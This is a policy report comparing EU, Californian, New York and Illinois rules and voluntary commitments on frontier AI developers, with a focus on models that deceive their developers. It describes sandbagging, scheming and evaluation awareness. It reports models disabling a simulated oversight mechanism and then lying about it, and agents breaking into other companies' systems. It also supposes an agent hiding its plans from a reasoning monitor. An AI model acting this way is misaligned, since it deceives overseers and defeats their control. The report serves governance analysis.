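# What laws, safety frameworks and voluntary commitments require of frontier AI developers when models deceive or cause harm

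## Deceptive AI behaviour and the kinds of rule that address it

Frontier AI developers are the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws on how these companies handle severe risks. The companies have also written their own safety policies and made promises to governments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine such laws, bills, codes and pledges. Four duties appear in all nine: the developer writes a safety framework, assesses its model's dangerous capabilities, takes measures against those dangers, and publishes the framework, sometimes with parts removed.

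All of this depends on the developer being able to find out what its model does, which is harder when the model misleads the people who test it.

### What people mean by "AI deception"

"Deceptive AI behaviour" often refers to people using AI to deceive other people. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, describes scams, fraud and blackmail that rely on AI-generated content, and notes that systematic data on how common they are remain limited. In these cases the model does what its user wants, and the ordinary law of fraud and extortion already applies to the user.

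A model can also manipulate its own users. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists "harmful manipulation" among four risks that developers must always consider. The Code defines this as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has no such category. Its closest provision covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does what would be "theft by false pretense" if a human did it. That provision applies only if the risk is of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that nudged an electorate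 towards false beliefs would seem to fall under the Code but not SB 53.

The main subject here is a model that misleads its developer or evaluators. The Code's glossary defines deception as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", and gives the example of a model that underperforms when it detects an evaluation. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state, one of which is a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This behaviour counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation that the developer designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

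Neither text makes deception depend on whether a model has intentions in the human sense. Bengio and colleagues likewise define deception and related capabilities only by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and make no assumption about consciousness. This leaves the line between deception and hallucination unclear. The Code lists a tendency to "hallucinate" (to produce false information as if it were fact) separately from a tendency to deceive, yet a model that regularly claimed to have run software tests it had never run would arguably meet the definition of deception, whatever the cause.

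Deception by a model is harder to regulate than fraud because the developer may be deceived too. Under a law like SB 53, a developer tests a model, compares the results with the thresholds in its safety framework, chooses safeguards to match, and publishes a summary. If the model deliberately underperforms in testing, the error carries through every later step, even if everyone at the company acts honestly. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so a developer fooled by its own model has probably broken no rule. Incident reporting has a similar gap, since the 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident and so never begins if the deception goes undetected.

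The Code addresses at least part of this problem by requiring developers that have signed it (Signatories) to use techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of deception during tests. It is unclear whether good enough techniques exist. In the early results that Bengio and colleagues review, models evaded oversight less after such efforts but did not stop entirely.

### Scheming, sandbagging, evaluation awareness and loss of control

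A model is *scheming* when it covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend while appearing to comply. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, use "covert scheming" to mean nearly the same thing: hidden secondary objectives behind outputs that look compliant. In an example reported by Bengio and colleagues, models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then, when questioned, made false statements about what they had done.

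*Sandbagging* is a narrower behaviour in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test. For example, a model might give wrong answers to questions about dangerous capabilities after reading that its developer would remove that knowledge if it scored highly. Safety frameworks usually tie stricter safeguards to higher measured capability, so sandbagging can leave a model with weaker safeguards than its actual ability calls for.

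*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a test in which OpenAI's o3 model generated intermediate reasoning text speculating about whether some nonsensical tasks were a "test scenario". A model may recognise a test and behave no differently, so evaluation awareness is not in itself deception. But it makes sandbagging easier, and it makes both good and bad test results weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Researchers also use the broader term "situational awareness", which includes a model's information about itself and about how people can modify it.

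*Loss of control* means that a developer or user can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a model. For example, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) might copy itself to outside servers and keep running after staff revoke its access. The Code describes loss of control in similar terms and names deception as one of its possible sources.

Other definitions are narrower. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for systems outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that escaped for a weekend before engineers shut it down might meet the Code's definition but would not meet theirs. SB 53 includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in its definition of catastrophic risk, but makes loss of control a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. These differences began to matter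 in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe scenarios are. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues consider human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, what they will tend to do, and where people will deploy them. Huang and colleagues give the main argument for acting before this disagreement is settled, which is that observers can fully confirm a loss of control only once it may be too late to reverse it.

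Lawmakers have not waited for agreement. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, point to provisions on loss of control in SB 53, the Code and a United States Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Huang and colleagues add China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models usually identify them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a FLOP as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which are roughly what a computer uses for decimals.

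Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. It then counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 operations, ten times as many. Both thresholds count total operations, so ten thousand chips each performing 10^15 operations a second would reach the European threshold in about twelve days and the Californian one in just under four months.

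The number of operations is a stand-in for capability. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, and more compute in initial training still tends to produce more capable ones. Because large training runs take a lot of planning, a developer can also know before the end of training, and often before the start, that it will cross the threshold. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, the law directs it to consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

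A training-compute threshold also determines which developers have duties without relying on the model's behaviour. This is useful for deceptive models, because a model can underperform on a capability test but has no comparable way to reduce the number of operations used to train it.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger, so a compute threshold can cover too many models. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its duties, and warned at publication that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 within a few years. A threshold can also miss dangerous models. Bengio and colleagues observe that capability gains come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, including using more computing power while a model works on an answer. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning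 towards its total, but its definition does not mention computing power used while a model is answering.

Under European law, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities pose none, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

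### Four kinds of instrument, and who can enforce them

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise, usually to governments. The best known are the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which 20 companies signed, according to CSIS. No regulator can fine a company just for breaking such a promise, so any pressure to keep it comes from publicity and the governments that received it. An American executive order of June 2026 on access to models before release also set up only a voluntary scheme.

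A *safety framework* is a developer's own written policy on severe risks. It typically commits the company to applying certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Without a law behind the framework, only the company can enforce it, and the company can also rewrite it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that California's SB 53 makes the commitments that the largest developers write into their frameworks legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state's Attorney General enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025).

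A *code of practice* sets out in detail one accepted way to obey a statute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU's Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, and Meta has declined. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. They have to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance and, as Kodama and Chen point out, may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, enforces the Act itself, and signing the Code changes how a developer proves that it complies.

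A *statute* binds developers whether or not they agree to it. The AI Act's rules for classifying models with systemic risk took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*. Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

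The statutes draw heavily on safety frameworks and voluntary commitments. California's legislature states in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. CSIS reaches a similar conclusion from the bills that failed. California's governor vetoed the more demanding SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, while bills closer to what companies already did became law. CSIS suggests that companies may prefer light rules partly because they want rules that suit different products and business models, and not necessarily because they want to do less about safety. The drawback is that these laws rely largely on developers' own tests to address deception.

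| Instrument | Kind | In force since | Main duty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary commitment | May 2024 | Manage severe risks under a published safety framework | CSIS |
| Developers' own frameworks | Safety framework | Varies; binding on large developers in California since 1 January 2026 | Apply the safeguards that the policy sets for each level of risk | Kodama and Chen |
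| EU AI Act, rules on models with systemic risk | Statute | 2 August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Future of Life Institute |
| The Code, safety and security chapter | Code of practice | August 2025 | Assess four specified risks, loss of control among them, and report to the AI Office | Kodama and Chen |
| California SB 53 | Statute | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | Morrison Foerster |
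| US executive order on pre-release access | Voluntary commitment | June 2026 | Participating companies give the federal government access to models before release | CSIS |
| Illinois SB 315 | Statute | Approved by June 2026 | Adopt a safety framework and undergo third-party evaluation | CSIS |
| New York RAISE Act | Statute | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a more detailed framework than California requires; report incidents within 72 hours | Kodama and Chen |

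## Which laws apply to which developer

Which laws apply to a developer depends mostly on its training compute, its revenue and where it offers its models. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the one that California, New York and Illinois use, and it applies regardless of revenue. The three states impose their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### The EU AI Act

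Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act contain the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright for general-purpose models of any size, and Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 contains the duties that matter most for deception and applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

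The lighter duties start at a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rules, gives the AI Office's threshold for a general-purpose model as 10^23 operations. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can also have duties under the Act, but only for its own modifications. The Code exempts most open-source models, but not those with systemic risk.

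The duties apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act is less clear about models that never reach the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. A developer that kept its most capable model for its own engineers might argue that the Act did not yet cover that model, although the Code expects Signatories to take safety measures throughout a model's life cycle.

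The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a developer released one model in July 2025 and its successor that September, the successor had to comply at once while the older model had two more years, even if far more people were using the older one.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI can point to the Code's measures to show how they comply with the Act, whereas Meta, which did not sign the Code, has to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act. Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen suggest that Meta could do this with a "gap analysis", which compares a company's measures with those in the Code. Latham & Watkins think the AI Office may in practice expect comparable standards from companies that did not sign, but point out that holding them to the Code would undermine its voluntary nature.

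Signatories get some leniency in return. The AI Office said that if they did not implement all their commitments immediately, it would still treat them as acting in good faith, and that full enforcement would begin in August 2026. The Office can still fine a Signatory, but will consider the company's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount.

Whether a developer signs the Code matters for deception because the Code is more specific than the Act. Article 55 refers to systemic risks in general, while the Code names loss of control as a risk that every Signatory must assess. Meta, which has not signed, has more freedom to argue that a different approach is enough, but it must justify that approach.

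### Article 5 and manipulative AI

Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, mentions deceptive techniques but addresses a different problem. It bans certain uses of AI, including systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has no compute threshold, and it applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. It would plausibly cover a companion app that pressured lonely users into handing over their savings.

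A model that deceives its developer during testing falls outside this ban. Article 5 restricts the companies that sell, supply or use an AI system, to protect the people it affects. When a model sandbags in a safety test, the developer is both the victim of the deception and the company the ban would punish. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, which is when developers run many of their evaluations. Any harm would usually fall on other people, after the developer had relied on the false result.

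The wording of Article 5 might fit some exceptional cases, such as when a company uses an agent in its own business and the agent lies to an employee, who then makes a seriously harmful decision. Even then, the rules on how a developer tests for deception would come from Article 55 and the Code, not from the ban.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 has applied in California since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A developer can therefore come under the law when a large enough training run starts, possibly months before release. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

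The text of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws, sets different duties for these two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers below the revenue threshold need only include basic facts in the transparency report, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. A smaller frontier developer must therefore report a critical incident in which a model deceived the developer to subvert its controls, but SB 53 does not require the developer to look for such behaviour.

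New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same compute and revenue thresholds. According to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

Large frontier developers must also register with New York by filing a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The statement names the company's contacts and, if the company is private, everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. The company renews the statement at least every two years and pays a share of the cost of administering the law. The Paypers, a news site, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened a registration portal and that a new office called DIGIT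 will oversee the companies.

New York's legislature rewrote RAISE in 2026, so older descriptions of it can mislead. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the Californian law with the earlier version of RAISE, which covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute and prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The current text contains neither provision.

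Under both California's and New York's laws, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute. A start-up that fine-tuned a very large open model with little compute of its own should therefore fall outside both laws, even if the finished model took more than 10^26 operations in total to produce. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies are not frontier developers under New York's law if they only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models.

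The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's thresholds match the other two states', but its duties start at different times. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large frontier developers need a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and must renew it every year. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a safety framework and undergo annual independent audits. The Act sets no later date for transparency reports or incident reports, so those duties appear to begin when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

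Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, since developers release their models in these states and across the country. The newer laws have brought back parts of SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed. The Future of Privacy Forum lists annual independent audits and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports among the provisions that legislators left out of SB 53. New York has since adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has adopted both.

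### Three invented developers

Suppose three developers trained their models themselves, released them after August 2025, and offer them in the EU and in all three states. Alder trained its largest model with 3 × 10^26 operations and had $2 billion in revenue last year. Birch used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and had $300 million in revenue, and Cedar used 2 × 10^25 operations and had $100 million.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
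|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Systemic-risk duties | All duties, including a safety framework | All duties, including registration, from 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Birch | Systemic-risk duties | Basic transparency report and incident reports | Basic transparency report and incident reports from 1 January 2027 | Basic transparency report and incident reports, apparently from 1 January 2027 |
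| Cedar | Systemic-risk duties, unless it successfully contests the presumption | None | None | None |

Cedar's duties differ the most between the EU and the American states. It is the smallest company but has the same basic duties in the EU as Alder, because training its model used twice the EU's compute threshold. The American state laws impose no duties on it, because the model used only a fifth of their threshold. If Cedar stopped offering the model in the EU, none of the four laws would require it to test for deception or report it.

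Birch's model used twelve times the EU's compute threshold, but Birch has only the lighter set of duties in the United States. Civil penalties in California and New York also apply only to large frontier developers, so it is unclear what would happen to Birch if it failed to report an incident.

A developer's legal status can change quickly. If Birch's revenue for 2026 came to $600 million, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. It could also become one if a company with higher revenue bought it, since the revenue test includes affiliates. Cedar would cross the American threshold if it used slightly more than 8 × 10^25 further operations on reinforcement learning for the same model.

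### Federal law and the FRONTIER Act

No federal statute imposes comparable duties on frontier developers. In a November 2026 summary, Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie describes federal policy as largely voluntary. He notes that several bipartisan bills would introduce mandatory duties but that none has become law.

Federal action has focused more on limiting what states can do. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, an executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. A Utah bill with the same compute threshold as California's died in the state senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called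 His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The executive branch's power to override state laws by itself is doubtful. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC makes the same objection to a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 were all still law in early December 2026.

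Congress does have this power, called preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, which includes Alder and Birch but not Cedar.

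Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from creating "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on incident reporting, independent audits and risk disclosure. Those subjects make up most of the three state laws. States could still enforce their general laws, regulate companies that deploy AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchasing.

The sponsors are now rewriting that section. On 19 November Trahan published a summary that changed it to "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. By 29 November she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends, it will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which begins in January 2027 with Democrats in control of both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in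 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of the coming AI legislation is unclear, and suggest that states may move faster than Congress.

The main argument for displacing state laws is that developers need one set of rules. The bill's sponsors say in their summary that uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, warned at a panel in December 2026 that states could define AI products differently and that the costs would fall most heavily on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035,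 mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

This is weak evidence for displacing the frontier laws in particular. CCIA's count covers state AI laws of every kind, and its estimate rests on its own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Few small businesses train models above 10^26 operations. The three frontier laws share most of their definitions nearly word for word, and a developer can often satisfy all of them by following the strictest, such as by reporting every incident within 72 hours. The patchwork argument would be stronger if more states passed frontier laws with different definitions. CSIS mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

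Opponents of displacement worry that Congress would replace state protections with something weaker. At the same panel, Butler said that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them, leaving ordinary legal rules to settle any direct conflicts. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected that a three-year freeze would be "a lifetime in AI". He had also signed a letter from 203 state lawmakers warning that technology companies would use such a freeze to get state laws struck down in court. Yet Fiefia told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is roughly the subject of the FRONTIER Act. He may disagree with the Act's supporters mostly about how far a federal law should reach beyond those risks.

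Floor preemption would answer much of Butler's objection, but companies could still face stronger rules in some states. Someone would also have to decide which law was more protective, which would be hard if a state law had a shorter reporting deadline than the federal one but a narrower definition of an incident.

The state laws partly address duplicate reporting. California and New York let their agencies designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule, and does so, also satisfies the state's reporting requirement. Illinois has a similar arrangement for its whole Act, but only if the federal rule also requires equivalent independent audits.

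### The United Kingdom, South Korea and China

South Korea has the closest equivalent to these laws. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to assess and reduce risks over the life cycle of AI systems that exceed a compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations. The United Kingdom has no statute specific to frontier models, and its AI Security Institute tests them under voluntary agreements with developers. China regulates mainly by type of service rather than by training compute. Its 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a service that could influence public opinion. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 discusses loss of control, but it is non-binding guidance.

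## What developers have promised voluntarily, and how far they have kept it

The larger developers promised the White House in 2023, and governments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, that they would manage severe risks themselves. Both promises came before California, New York or Illinois had passed a law on frontier AI. Six companies made further promises to the White House in September 2026, after agents built by two of them had broken into other companies' systems.

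### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the eight commitments and scores all sixteen companies on them.

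Two of the promises concern product safety. Companies would "red-team" their models (probe them for dangerous behaviour) and share information about risks with governments and each other. Two more concern security. Companies would protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The other four cover marking AI-generated content, reporting publicly on what models can do, researching risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

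None of the eight promises, as Wang and colleagues summarize them, mentions a model that deceives its developer. The promise on marking content addresses people who pass off AI-generated images or recordings as real. The red-teaming promise comes closest to addressing loss of control, because it covers autonomous system control as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

The July version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company slightly behind the leaders could have released one model after another without the promises ever applying. The September version fixed this by comparing each new model with the company's own most advanced one.

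The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. It is unclear whether a state law such as SB 53 would count as such regulation. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, but that did not undo the companies' commitments.

### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' wording. For example, the promise on societal risks became four questions, including whether the company advances AI safety research. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. The researchers searched these documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more.

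The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60 per cent. On six of the eight promises, at least one company got full marks.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. These scores are also the hardest to interpret. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some signatories also have less to guard because they develop few models of their own.

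The high scores need similar caution. A company that can point to some safety research earns the same point whether the research is excellent or trivial. The study also can't show whether the promises changed companies' behaviour, since it has no scores from before July 2023. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may have done well simply because they are large AI developers that publish a lot.

The study contains very little about deception. Its most relevant indicators measure whether a company red-teamed its models and whether it covered the listed risks. A developer could earn full points on these indicators with tests that a sandbagging model would pass.

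Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments, because the White House created no way to monitor them. They recommend that future promises specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and require public reporting, perhaps six months after signing.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted in May 2024, are more specific about severe risks. The signatories included OpenAI, xAI, Samsung, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, which fits CSIS's count of 20.

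Each company must set the threshold at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "deemed intolerable". The UK government's press release adds that companies will take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The company still makes the decision. A company might set its threshold for loss of control at a model that can copy itself to outside servers without staff noticing, or it might set no threshold for that risk.

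The company must explain how it will find out whether a model is near a threshold. The press release gives misuse by "bad actors" as its example. It doesn't prescribe a particular test or call for checks on whether a model is underperforming.

Companies were to publish a safety framework containing the thresholds and methods before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, they also agreed to maintain internal governance for these risks, give it enough resources, and be open about how they carry out the commitments.

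**Stopping if the risk is too high.** Companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. This is the strongest promise in any of the texts, since it covers building a model as well as releasing it. But each company sets its own threshold, measures its own model and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. An outsider could show that a company had broken the promise only if the company published a clear threshold, reported a result above it and went ahead anyway.

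None of these duties singles out deception or loss of control. A separate agreement between governments at Seoul came closer, with 27 countries undertaking to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* notes that these might include a model's ability to evade human oversight. The agreement did not oblige any company to adopt a threshold.

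### How many companies published a framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 12 companies had frameworks, more than double the number before that year. That implies that only about five had one at the start of 2025, a few weeks before the summit deadline. The count does not show how many of the others met that deadline.

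Even if all 12 companies with frameworks were among the 20 Seoul signatories, about eight signatories would still have had no framework nine months after the deadline. The number without one could be somewhat lower, because Bengio and colleagues give 12 as a minimum. So at least several companies seem to have missed the deadline for the only Seoul promise that had one.

Still, the number of frameworks grew quickly, though it is hard to say how much of this was due to the Seoul summit. Some developers had frameworks before the summit, and others may have expected laws to require them soon. The count also measures only whether a framework exists, so it would include one that says almost nothing about deception.

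Much less evidence shows whether developers have kept the promise to stop. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. That resembles what the company promised at Seoul, but withholding a finished model is different from not developing it.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

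In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary federal review of certain frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that 17 months earlier he had revoked the Biden order, which placed mandatory requirements on developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the new order.

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft had signed the 2023 commitments. Its chief executive attended the accord meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

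The Accord describes four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. The original document set no dates for these layers, but officials and the companies agreed on some dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

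| Layer | What the company promises | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an outsider assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
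| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the team and the auditor | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord is more relevant to deception than the earlier promises were. "Alignment" roughly means that a model pursues the aims its developer intended, so monitoring it should include looking for scheming. The companies also promise to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done. But none of the four layers mentions deception by name. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist whom Nautilus cites, points out that the Accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure either.

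The auditor is also required to assess only whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Suppose a company monitors its agents by having a second model read their reasoning, and an agent has learned to keep its plans out of that reasoning. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitor was operating as intended while the agent went on scheming. A stricter audit would check whether the monitor could catch a model that was trying to avoid it, which the Accord neither forbids nor requires. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

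Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, objects that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. The former official also considers the document less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

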